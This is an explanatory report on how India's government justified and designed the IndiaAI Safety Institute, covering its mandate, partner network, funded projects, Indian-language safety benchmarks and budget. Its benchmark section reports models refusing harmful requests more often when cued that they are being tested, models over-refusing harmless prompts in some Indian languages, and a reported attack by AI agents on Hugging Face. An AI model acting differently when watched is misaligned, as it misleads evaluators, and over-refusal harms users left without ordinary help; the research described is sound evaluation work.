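# How India's government justified and designed the IndiaAI Safety Institute

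## The January 2025 announcement and the reasons the government gave

On 30 January 2025, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a body for AI safety research, in New Delhi. His ministry (MeitY) runs the IndiaAI Mission, the country's main AI programme, and planned to build up the Institute inside it. In October 2026, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, still referred to the Institute's formal establishment as a future step, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

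The Institute was a secondary item in the announcement. The press release, MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), begins with ten companies' offer to rent out more than 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. The government would pay up to 40% of the cost for eligible users. The ministry also called for proposals to build Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt, and required developers to train them on Indian datasets. It chose to fund 18 AI applications in agriculture, learning disabilities, and climate and disaster management.

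Four sentences of the release describe the Institute itself, and they give no budget, director or opening date. The government's other release that evening was the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025). Its headline and four subheadings cover cheap computing, Indian models, applications and the hosting of the Chinese model DeepSeek on Indian servers, but do not mention the Institute.

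### AI safety institutes and the IndiaAI Mission

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models for risks and develops methods for measuring them. The idea came out of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something similar by October 2024: the UK, the US, Japan, the EU, Singapore, France and Canada. It identifies the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with common features. All three are technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and none has regulatory powers. They mainly run safety evaluations, in which researchers give a model tasks to find out what it can do in areas such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological misuse.

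Outside that group, the arrangements differ considerably. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act. Singapore gave the job to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj note in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Budgets ranged from £100 million until 2030 in Britain to $10 million for 2024/25 in the US.

India had joined only part of this process. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and took part in the ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. But it did not sign the statement of intent to form an international network of institutes, which ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul.

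The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of about Rs 10,372 crore (roughly Rs 104 billion). The mission has seven parts, which the government calls pillars. Six cover computing, skills, startup finance, Indian-built models, public datasets and applications. The seventh, Safe and Trusted AI, pays for responsible-AI tools, self-assessment checklists and governance guidelines. The ministry put the Institute under this pillar.

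### The 2024 consultation

Policy researchers were asking for an Indian institute before the government publicly took up the idea. In June 2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that one would give the Mission's safety work expertise and institutional backing, and would keep India involved in international discussions. They also expected companies to support it, partly because national testing capacity could help "counteract burdensome regulation". In a September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Rudra Chaudhuri was still sketching what an institute might look like "if the Indian government were to consider it seriously".

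Abhishek Singh, the official in charge of the IndiaAI Mission, chaired MeitY's consultation on 7 October 2024. The fullest public account is second-hand. OdishaBytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* summarises a Hindustan Times report based on accounts from six people aware of the matter. Officials told participants that the institute would help set standards, frameworks and guidelines without acting as a regulator or stifling innovation. The ministry had sent questions beforehand to Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, industry bodies, several Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), consultancies and civil society groups. The questions covered the institute's objectives, structure and partners, how it could develop safety tools suited to India, and how it could win partners and support, including abroad.

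At least one of the written answers is public. In *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), the Digital Empowerment Foundation, a New Delhi non-profit that works with marginalised communities, asked for a much more forceful body than officials had in mind. It wanted civil society organisations to hold at least 20% of the places on a multi-stakeholder body, and the institute to help develop ways for people to seek redress. It asked for regular third-party testing schemes for both Indian and foreign systems. It also proposed that every AI innovation have its own safety committee, with one outside member from a list kept by the institute, and that nobody deploy the technology until the committee had cleared it. This clearance requirement amounts to a licensing system, though the institute itself would not issue the licences.

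The reported "consensus" against regulatory powers comes from a roundtable that the law firm Ikigai Law hosted after the ministry's consultation, not from the consultation itself. Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the roundtable, which had more than 20 participants from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society. They agreed that the institute should not have regulatory powers like those of the EU's AI Office and should advise, build skills and promote voluntary standards. Ikigai Law specialises in advising technology businesses, and its write-up attributes no view to any named participant. The agreement is evidence of what the participants thought, but it does not show that everyone MeitY consulted thought the same, and the foundation's submission suggests otherwise.

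Participants at the roundtable also asked for safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for comparing models) that reflect India's languages and social conditions, and for less duplication between ministries. Several favoured a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office assigns work to outside partner institutions. Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, one of the groups that had received the ministry's questions, recommended the same structure and an advisory role. In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024) also argued on diplomatic grounds that India could run the first such institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between rich and developing countries. In January, MeitY adopted the hub-and-spoke model but not the 20% quota or the clearance committees.

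### Advisor or regulator

The case for a purely advisory institute is that companies cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them. The British experience partly supports this. Companies at Bletchley committed to independent testing of their latest models, and the UK institute had tested five by June 2024 without any regulatory powers. Tech Policy Press' *AI safety institutes crop up around the world* objected to the Indian proposal on the grounds that industry can choose whether to comply with frameworks of this kind.

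Senior officials leaned towards an advisory approach. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said the ministry was working on a way to assess safety and trust in AI products but did not want to start with regulation because it might hurt innovation (Deccan Herald, *Work on to assess safety of AI*). The government as a whole was more divided. In November, Carnegie Endowment (2024) researchers found factions that wanted more regulation, and one key official told them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about AI risks.

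On 20 December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, asked whether the government envisaged the institute "as an advisor and not a regulator" and whether it had finalised a procedure for selecting members. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, replied to both questions together in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Prasada cited a Stanford University ranking that put India among the top four countries in AI, described progress on all seven pillars and attached a list of 27 planned data labs. He mentioned the institute only in the last paragraph, where he said the government had held a consultation on the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model" and wanted it to be a key pillar of AI governance. He did not say whether it would be an advisor or a regulator, or how its members would be chosen.

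Much of the reply looks like standard text about the Mission, so habit may explain the omission just as well as evasion. But officials had told companies and non-profits in October that the body would not regulate, and Prasada could have repeated this in one sentence. The ministry most likely had a firm preference but had not made a formal decision.

The January release did not explicitly state whether the Institute would be an advisor or a regulator either, but it describes an advisor, since nothing in it would let the Institute compel a company to do anything. Singh later explained the policy behind this in The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI* (2025), warning that early regulation might give big technology companies an advantage and hold back Indian ones. Whether India will regulate AI more directly is still undecided. In October 2026 Vaishnaw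 promised a consultation paper on the subject within a month, but by 6 December the ministry had delayed it, citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

### The stated reasons

MeitY's broadest reason for the Institute was "to address AI risks & Safety Challenges", but the ministry did not say which risks. The Bletchley Declaration, which India had signed 14 months earlier, is more specific. It names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern and distinguishes deliberate misuse from unintended problems of control. The description of the Institute includes none of this. It leaves unclear whether the main worry is a model that helps someone build a weapon, a biased medical tool or a faked video of a politician, and these require different staff and tests.

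The ministry was more definite about the research it wanted. The Institute would advance "indigenous research and development" on Indian datasets, suited to India's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. There is a safety argument for this. Sahiba had pointed out that the harms of AI differ between cultural settings, and participants at the Ikigai Law roundtable worried about unrepresentative data and multilingual use. A model that behaves well in English tests may behave differently in Marathi, and a foreign institute has little reason to check. But this argument is not explicit in the release. "Indigenous" can also be an industrial aim, and the release's call for Indian foundation models uses almost the same language about datasets and context.

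Finally, the Institute would work with "all relevant stakeholders", including universities, startups, industry and government departments, to ensure safety, security and trust. This describes how the Institute would operate more than why it should exist.

Vaishnaw tied safety to the planned Indian model when he spoke to the press that day. The Week (2025) quoted him calling the safe and ethical deployment of AI a "top priority for the government". The Press Information Bureau release describes India as "a trusted nation among the comity of nations" and adds that an Indian model would help the country become a more reliable source of ethical AI, which makes safety partly a selling point. Vaishnaw also said that the Institute would follow a "techno-legal approach", which combines existing law with technical safeguards. MeitY stated the Institute's purpose most plainly in a social media post,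 which said that it would enable researchers and developers to develop "tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety".

### An institute or more research grants?

The open funding call in the release gives a better idea of priorities than the description of the Institute does. MeitY invited proposals on five themes:

- watermarking and labelling
- ethical AI frameworks
- AI risk assessment and management
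- stress testing tools
- deepfake detection tools

Two of the five themes concern synthetic media, meaning images, sound or video that AI has made or altered. Risk assessment and stress testing could in principle cover the dangerous capabilities that the British and American institutes look for, but the release does not define either term. The list does not include cyberattacks, biological misuse or loss of control. It also does not mention Indian languages, even though linguistic diversity is one of the reasons for having the Institute.

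The emphasis on deepfakes is a little odd because, a few months earlier, Krishnan had said that existing law was "reasonably effective" against deepfakes and misrepresentation in the 2024 elections, as reported in Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon*. The two positions are compatible, since police and courts need tools to identify a fake before they can apply any law to it. Deepfakes have also remained a priority. In October 2026, Vaishnaw described them as a major focus of the promised paper on regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

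None of this yet requires an institute. MeitY was already backing research of the kind it described. The January release's section on the Institute lists the same eight projects that Prasada had reported to parliament in December. The call for new proposals probably also predates the announcement, because IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) links to a notice of a call for Safe and Trusted AI projects dated 10 December 2024. A university team that wins one of these grants does the same work with or without the Institute. The Institute also risks overlapping with existing bodies, which Araujo and colleagues list among the standard criticisms of such institutes. The Digital Empowerment Foundation had warned the ministry that existing bodies, such as the government's computer emergency response team, already covered oversight, risk management and education.

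India's diversity is a stronger reason for creating a permanent body. A benchmark in a dozen Indian languages is useful only if somebody keeps it up to date, runs it on each new model and publishes the results. Fixed-term research grants seldom pay for that work. But MeitY did not say that the Institute would test models itself, or that any developer had agreed to give it access.

The January release leaves out the best argument for a named institute, which is that a scattered group of grant holders cannot represent India in the network of institutes that other governments had set up. Mohanty and Bharadwaj, Sahiba and the Ikigai Law participants all made some version of this point, and MeitY had asked in October what role the institute should play in global discussions and standards.

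A defender of the government could reply that a press release does not need to define an institute's full mandate, and that it made sense to start with a loose one inside a programme that already had money and staff. A narrow list of risks might only have repeated British and American priorities. Critics had faulted the first institutes for neglecting bias and fairness, and Araujo and colleagues thought a second wave with broader aims might suit developing countries better, with India as their example. Singh's policy of regulating only harm, and leaving that to each sector's regulator, also creates a need for shared expertise. A banking or health regulator that has to judge whether an AI system caused damage needs tests and technical advice, and it would be wasteful for each regulator to build its own team.

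This is a good argument for an institute, and better than the one the ministry published. It depends on the Institute doing what grants cannot: keeping permanent staff, maintaining tests, and dealing with regulators and foreign institutes. Twenty months after the announcement, there was little sign of this work. On 1 October 2026, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was still arguing that India needed one. A week later, at the event where Shrivastava spoke of the Institute as still to be constituted, Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur, which holds one of the eight original projects, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark".

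## A network of partner institutions instead of a single laboratory

MeitY planned to get its benchmarks and other safety tools from outside institutions. On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI, the office that runs the IndiaAI Mission from day to day, invited organisations to become partners of the Institute. It set a deadline of 9 June and later moved it to 9 July. According to the call, the Institute "has been established" and has a mandate in four parts:

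- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- frameworks, guidelines, protocols and best practices for governing AI in India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems"

The preparedness item comes closest to the British institute's work on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), but the call does not explain what preparing would involve. The mandate does not mention testing models before their release. Yet the call makes the Institute responsible for "protecting Indian citizens from any harm from the use of AI", which no advisory body could do.

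### What partners had to offer

Almost any kind of Indian organisation could apply, including public and private universities, research institutes, companies, startups, trusts and government agencies. Each partner would set up a Cell, a dedicated unit for work assigned by the Institute. Together the Cells would form the Institute's "decentralised capacity". Under the call, each partner's work would be "dynamic" and change with the needs of the field, whereas a research grant normally pays for one agreed project.

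The submission guidelines set more demanding conditions. Kumar reports in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* that the head of a Cell must have more than ten years' experience in AI. The Cell also needs at least three technical staff, one of whom must work at MeitY in New Delhi. The partner must pay at least half of the project's cost and cannot spend the government's share on hardware.

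fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, adds that Indian citizens or people of Indian origin must hold at least 51% of an applicant's shares, and that subsidiaries of foreign corporations cannot apply. This rules out the Indian arms of Google and Microsoft, both of which had received MeitY's questions in 2024. It does not rule out Indian companies that build AI models themselves.

Suppose a state university in Assam has a small group that studies how chatbots answer medical questions in Assamese. The university can apply if it already has a lab with workstations, servers and project staff, and has published relevant research. The group writes one proposal of up to 20 pages covering every area it wants to work in, because a second application would disqualify the university. It picks two of the seven available areas, testing and data standards. The others are safety research, legal and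 ethical frameworks, training, product development, and AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems). The university could also apply jointly with a medical college if the proposal sets out who does what.

If IndiaAI accepts the university, the Institute decides what the new Cell will do. According to fundsforNGOs' summary of the guidelines, it considers the partner's expertise, the areas it offered to work in, its detailed proposal for each area, the people in the Cell and the Institute's work plan. The Institute might ask the Assamese group to write 2,000 test questions about unsafe drug advice, and ask a better-equipped IIT to run them on commercial chatbots. If the Assamese part costs one crore (ten million) rupees, the university has to pay at least half of that. It also has to send one of its technical staff to Delhi.

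The call gives no date for a decision. As of early December 2026, 17 months after the deadline, IndiaAI does not appear to have published the name of any partner, so the university might well still be waiting. CeRAI, a responsible-AI centre at IIT Madras, has a web page titled *AISI (AI Safety Institute)*, but the page is blank and its title does not show that the centre is a partner.

### The "virtual institute"

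On 15 September 2025, Vaishnaw described the network as if it were already at work. He called the Institute "a virtual institute", a network in which each node had "taken one problem to solve for" (Daily Excelsior, *India adopts techno legal approach for AI safety*).

He probably meant the teams that held research grants. In January, IndiaAI had described partners as "joining the hub and taking up projects" under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, and MeitY was already backing eight such projects. Three weeks after the speech, the Press Information Bureau announced five more, which IndiaAI had picked from more than 400 proposals to its December 2024 call for projects (PIB, 2025). All thirteen projects therefore came from calls issued before the call for partners.

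Vaishnaw described a research programme, whereas the May call describes something closer to an institute, because a Cell is a standing group that the Institute can redirect. If a new model turned out to be unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems, the Institute could in principle ask three Cells to set aside their work and examine it. It could not easily ask the same of a team with a grant to detect deepfakes, which would work on deepfakes until the grant ran out.

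### How the British institute differs

Britain set up its institute to build the government's own ability to test frontier models, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj explain. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) describes a grant competition that funds researchers in universities, industry labs and civil society to study how society can manage the changes AI brings. Britain therefore has a network too, but the institute (now called the AI Security Institute) evaluates models itself and does not depend on the network for its core work.

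Under the Indian plan, most of the technical staff would work for the partners. Ten partners would supply at least thirty technical people, ten of whom would be based at the ministry. Those ten could make a useful central team, but they would presumably remain employees of ten different universities and companies, which might want them back.

Security would be harder to manage across a network than in a single laboratory. A company that lets outsiders test an unreleased model wants to know who can use it and who will see the results, particularly if the tests concern weapons or cyberattacks. The British institute can vouch for its own staff, but ten Cells would be spread across ten campuses or offices with different servers, visitors and working practices. The reported conditions require universities to have an existing lab but do not mention security vetting or protected computing, and a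 Cell could not use its grant to buy secure machines. Remote access would solve part of the problem by keeping the model on the developer's computers, but each Cell would still need confidentiality terms and rules for handling dangerous findings.

Britain also had the promises on testing that companies made at Bletchley. No comparable agreement between a developer and the Indian Institute seems to be public, which is awkward given the risks Indian officials now cite. Business Standard reported that in October 2026 Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos, a highly restricted frontier model, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as reasons for proper regulation and guardrails. Nobody can test a restricted model without its developer's permission. A developer willing to give permission would want to negotiate with a single team, and the Institute has not publicly named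 anyone who could lead such a team.

The British institute was also quicker. It tested its first five models within about seven months of the Bletchley summit, while IndiaAI took almost ten months to go from its December 2024 call to announcing five projects. Shrivastava said that in AI "things are changing on a week-to-week basis". Cells should help with this, since giving a new task to an existing team is much faster than running another grant competition, but only once they exist and somebody at the centre can direct them.

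### Whether a network suits India

India did not have to copy Britain, and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, opens by remarking that the country "rarely does anything the way in which it 'ought' to be done". Much of the expertise the Institute needs is already in universities, and a professor at an IIT can lead a Cell without leaving a permanent job for a government contract. Singapore's university-based institute is a precedent.

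The network is also cheap, because partners bring their own labs and pay at least half the cost. This matters because the Safe and Trusted AI pillar has the smallest allocation of the Mission's seven pillars, according to figures in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

Regional reach is probably the best argument for the design. A laboratory in Delhi would struggle to recruit people who understand how a chatbot might mislead patients in Assamese, Tamil, Marathi and a dozen other languages. However, the reported terms keep costs down in a way that makes this reach harder to achieve, because partners must provide the lab and half the money. An old, well-funded IIT can do this more easily than a state university in the north-east, although joint applications might help.

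Splitting up the work also makes it less clear who is responsible for the result. Suppose the Assamese questions miss a common and dangerous kind of drug advice. The university wrote them, the IIT ran them and the Institute divided the work. Somebody has to notice the gap, correct the questions and tell any regulator who relied on the scores. A strong central office could do this, but a small one that mainly assigns tasks might not.

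Conflicts of interest are another weakness. Kumar recommends the scheme to startups partly because they can "shape the regulatory future of AI in India". A company might write the benchmark that customers later use to judge its product. Neither the call nor the two summaries of the guidelines mentions a rule against this. Britain's institute also depends on the goodwill of AI companies, but it does not ask them to staff its core testing team.

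A network therefore suits language tests, training and research on Indian conditions well, but is much less suited to testing unreleased frontier models. India could do both kinds of work if the Cells wrote the tests and a small permanent team in Delhi ran the sensitive ones.

### Legal status and staff

MeitY may be moving towards such an arrangement. In 2026 it sought a director for the Institute, and the job description in Digital India Corporation's *Director* goes further than the 2025 mandate. The director would oversee "AI model evaluation, red-teaming and risk assessment programmes" for systems developed and deployed in India. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The director would also recruit researchers, engineers and policy specialists to work under the Institute.

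The same advertisement said the director's tasks at the Institute would include the "finalisation of its scope of work" and putting the hub-and-spoke model into operation. Applications closed on 2 June 2026, 16 months after Vaishnaw's announcement. The 2025 guidelines had made the Institute's work plan one of the factors in assigning tasks to partners, but a year later the Institute was still recruiting the director who would settle what its work was. By early December 2026, no appointment appeared to have been made public.

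IndiaAI then advertised for a general manager for the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar, with a closing date of 21 September 2026. According to the advertisement, Digital India Corporation's *General Manager*, the manager would support the Institute's "establishment and build-out", including its "institutional design". The manager would also lead the evaluation and benchmarking of AI models, which overlaps with the director's job.

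Both are contract posts, as was a more junior one that IndiaAI (2026) advertised in January for an assistant manager to track the pillar's projects. IndiaAI asked for experience in technology policy and project management but not in AI research, called the position "purely temporary" and reserved the right to end it with a month's notice. These terms may be adequate for managing grants, but they would make it harder to keep a specialist testing team together, especially when AI companies want to hire the same people.

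The January advertisement describes IndiaAI as an "Independent Business Division" that MeitY set up within the Digital India Corporation, which runs several of the government's digital programmes. This division carries out the Mission, and the Institute belongs to one of the Mission's pillars. No statute, registration or government order establishing the Institute as a separate legal entity seems to be public, so a partner would probably have to sign its agreement with IndiaAI or the corporation.

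The IndiaAI Mission, which oversees the Institute, also has a new chief executive. Saurabh Vijay, who heads the authority that runs India's biometric identity system, took charge on 5 June 2026, three days after applications for the post of Institute director closed (webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026)).

Official descriptions of the Institute's status are inconsistent. The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026* reports that, almost three months after the call for partners, the government told parliament in a written reply that India "has established" the Institute. LatestLY's *India to Host AI Impact Summit in February 2026* dates what appears to be the same reply to 30 July 2025. In February 2026, a government paper from PIB described India as "establishing new institutions", including the Institute. In October, Shrivastava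 said the Mission intended to add safety projects after the Institute's "formal constitution".

The most charitable explanation is that officials used "established" for the decision to have an institute, with a name, a mandate and a place in the Mission, and "constitution" for the later step of creating the organisation. If so, nobody misled parliament. But other policies already rely on the organisation. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), for example, rely on it for "technical validation & safety research". A university deciding in June 2025 whether to commit three technical staff and half the cost of a Cell had good reason to think it was joining an existing organisation.

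## The research projects, Indian languages and the money

Thirteen research projects are the part of the plan that clearly exists. IndiaAI had chosen eight of them by December 2024, before Vaishnaw announced the Institute, and it added the other five in October 2025. A year later Shrivastava still put the number at thirteen, according to Business Standard.

MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), a written answer to parliament, lists the first eight. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists the other five.

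| Problem | Project | Teams | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets | IIT Roorkee | First |
| Bias | Less biased medical image analysis and diagnosis | NIT Raipur | First |
| Bias | Fairness certification tool | IIIT Delhi, TEC | First |
| Bias | Gender bias in language models for agriculture | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Second |
| Auditing | ParakhAI, a toolkit for involving citizens in audits | Civic Data Labs | First |
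| Deepfakes | Saakshya, a detection and governance framework | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Second |
| Deepfakes | AI Vishleshak, for faked video, audio and signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic service | Second |
| Deepfakes | Real-time detection of cloned voices | IIT Kharagpur | Second |
| Testing language models | Track-LLM, a governance testing framework | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | First |
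| Testing language models | Anvil, a penetration testing tool | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Second |
| Privacy and security | Attack-resistant training across separate computers | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | First |
| Privacy and security | Explainable analysis of activity in crowds | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph | First |
| Unlearning | Removing specific knowledge from generative models | IIT Jodhpur | First |

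The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), which writes telecoms standards for the government, is a partner in three projects, and a state forensic service is a partner in a fourth. So at least these four have a likely official user.

Three of the five projects chosen in the second round are about deepfakes. None is about watermarking, the first theme MeitY had listed for that round. Anvil is probably closest to the British institute's work, because it involves penetration testing, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The crowd project is an odd fit, because it looks more like a surveillance tool with privacy protection than a safeguard for AI. No project description mentions biological misuse or loss of control.

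### Three of the projects in detail

The unlearning project at IIT Jodhpur deals with models that generate images. These models are trained on huge collections of pictures, including some whose influence a developer would like to remove, such as nude images. Retraining a model without those pictures costs too much, so researchers try to remove the unwanted concept from the trained model. This tends to remove similar concepts too, so a model made to forget one breed of spaniel may also lose the ability to generate others.

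Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, describe a method called FADE that protects these neighbours. The model first draws a batch of pictures of each concept on a list. A second program converts every picture into a set of numbers and averages them for each concept. The five concepts with averages most similar to the target's become the protected neighbours. The researchers then train a small add-on to the model with three goals:

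- to move the target away from its original position among the model's concepts
- to push it towards a neutral, "null" concept
- to keep the output for the neighbours as it was

They tested this on dogs, flowers and birds. After FADE erased the Welsh springer spaniel, the model failed to produce a recognisable one 99.6% of the time, while a classifier still recognised the neighbouring breeds in 92.6% of cases. An older method, ESD, erased the spaniel completely but left the neighbouring breeds recognisable only 20% of the time. FADE also removed about 88% of the nudity that a detector found in the original model's pictures.

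On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines erasure with retention, FADE scored between 94.6 and 98.6 in the automatic tests, but only 59.5 when 40 volunteers judged it. It still beat the other methods they judged. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and no Indian data. No unlearning method can stop people who have already downloaded an open model from using the old version.

The fairness project at IIIT Delhi has produced Nishpaksh, a tool that automates a standard TEC published in 2023. For example, a bank could use it when seeking to certify a model that approves loans.

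1. The bank's staff answer a questionnaire about the model's data, design, deployment and human oversight, and rate the risk of bias in seven areas from very low to very high.
2. They choose fairness measures and acceptable limits for lending.
3. The tool runs the model on test data and compares groups of applicants.

One of the measures is the difference in approval rates. If the model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 0.15, and zero would mean parity. The tool combines several such measures into a Bias Index:

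BI = √[(1/n) Σ (Mⱼ − M′ⱼ)²]

Here Mⱼ is the model's result on measure j, M′ⱼ is the result of a baseline model trained to be fair, and n is the number of measures. The final Fairness Score is 1 minus the root mean square of the indices for each sensitive attribute, such as sex.

Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, tried the tool on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by American defendants, using race and sex. They describe their baseline as the closest to parity, but in their results table it does worse than the deliberately race-biased model on all five measures. The gap in favourable predictions, for instance, is 0.187 for the baseline and 0.106 for the biased model. The table may have two columns swapped. Its figures for "equalized odds" are also too small to fit the paper's formula.

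The index measures distance from the baseline in either direction, which is a problem if the other numbers are right. The race-biased model would get a Bias Index of about 0.20 for being fairer than the "fair" one. A bank or regulator should want an explanation before relying on such a certificate.

According to IIIT Delhi, Nishpaksh currently works only for supervised models on tabular data, such as a model trained on past loan applications and their outcomes, so it cannot assess a chatbot. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) proposes extending the TEC standard to images, text and generative AI. TEC is also preparing a similar standard for the robustness of AI in telecoms networks, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025).

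Much less is public about Saakshya, the deepfake detector that IIT Jodhpur is developing with IIT Madras. Its full title calls it a "multi-agent, RAG-enhanced framework". In a multi-agent system, several AI programs divide a task. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means a model looks up documents before it answers. One agent might examine a face, another the sound, and a third might look up the relevant rules, but this is a guess from the title. No results appear to be public.

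### Indian contexts and languages

Of the thirteen project descriptions, only the one for IIIT Delhi's fairness tool mentions the Indian context, and none mentions an Indian language. The descriptions of the first eight projects are single sentences in MeitY's January release, and those of the other five are titles and one-line summaries in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting-edge solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

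The projects' short descriptions are weak evidence of whether they cover Indian languages. The agriculture project will almost certainly have to handle them, and a detector of cloned voices would be of limited use in India if it worked only in English. But the government had promised research on Indian datasets, and the published experiments from Jodhpur and Delhi used data on dog breeds and American defendants.

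Languages matter because models learn to refuse dangerous requests mainly from examples in English. If somebody asks a chatbot in Kannada for help forging an identity document, it may be capable of answering in Kannada, but the refusals it learned in English may not extend to that request.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured how often four models refused harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. The researchers also varied the cues about whether the model was in ordinary use or being tested. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused in English and Telugu.

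| Model | English, ordinary use | Telugu, ordinary use | English, explicit test | Telugu, explicit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 66.8 | 91.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 | 64.3 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9 | 91.5 | 87.9 | 94.0 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 76.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 |

The two Chinese Qwen models refused far less often in Telugu than in English, and Qwen3 did even worse in Kannada, at 63.8%. Google's Gemma was safer in Telugu than in English, while Sarvam-M, an Indian model, varied least. So a model's score in one language can't be used to predict how it will behave in another, or even whether it will do better or worse.

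The explicit test cue matters just as much for anyone designing an Indian benchmark. It raised refusals for every model in every language. It also shrank Qwen3's gap between English and Kannada from 17 percentage points to less than three, so a tester who made the purpose obvious would have missed most of that gap.

Models can also refuse too often. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that Mixtral and Qwen models disproportionately refused harmless prompts in Tamil, Odia and Bengali. Such refusals could leave a farmer without an answer to an ordinary question about pesticide. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini gave a lower share of safe answers in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. All these models are more than a year old. Newer ones may do better, but somebody has to repeat the tests to find out.

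### Has India produced a safety benchmark?

Vatsa, also one of FADE's developers, said in October 2026 that India had yet to produce one. Taken literally, this is wrong, because MeitY had published *Inspect India Evals* (2026) in July. Its six sets of tests cover factual knowledge in Indian languages, social bias (including caste), harmful requests, persistent attempts to get round a refusal, cultural knowledge and India's digital public services. Sahoo and colleagues had also published IndiBias, a dataset on bias, in 2024, and *FairI Tales* (2025) evaluated bias and stereotypes in Indian contexts.

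A foreign institute would be unlikely to build a test like MeitY's on public services, which covers Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and UPI, the payments network. A model should explain how to enrol in Aadhaar but refuse to help someone fake an identity check, and it loses marks for getting either wrong. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, had scores ranging from 20% to 100%.

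The multilingual safety test is less informative because all five models refused every harmful prompt, so it cannot show which model is safer. It uses 50 prompts in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, which would make 250 in total, though the paper gives the total as 200. MeitY's prompts may have been too easy. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, one of the five models, Sarvam-M, refused only 77% to 82% of harmful requests in the same languages under ordinary conditions. The two results do not contradict each other, because the prompts and scoring differ.

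Vatsa also complained that AI models do not use benchmarks developed independently in India. This complaint is harder to dismiss than the first. MeitY's package runs on Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and two of its six parts adapt existing English-language tests. Borrowing the software was sensible, since it lets other institutes run the Indian tests easily. A developer would answer Vatsa's complaint by using the Indian tests before releasing a model in India.

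### What the pillar can afford

MeitY's answer to parliament of 7 February 2025 confirms that the Safe and Trusted AI pillar has Rs 20.46 crore over five years.

| Part of the Mission | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre (Indian models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
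| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | |

The Mission has set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency as for safety. BharatGen, a separate government-backed project to build Indian language models, has Rs 235.16 crore, more than eleven times the safety pillar's allocation. The Mission's total was the same as in March 2024, so the Institute's announcement had brought no new money into the Mission as a whole.

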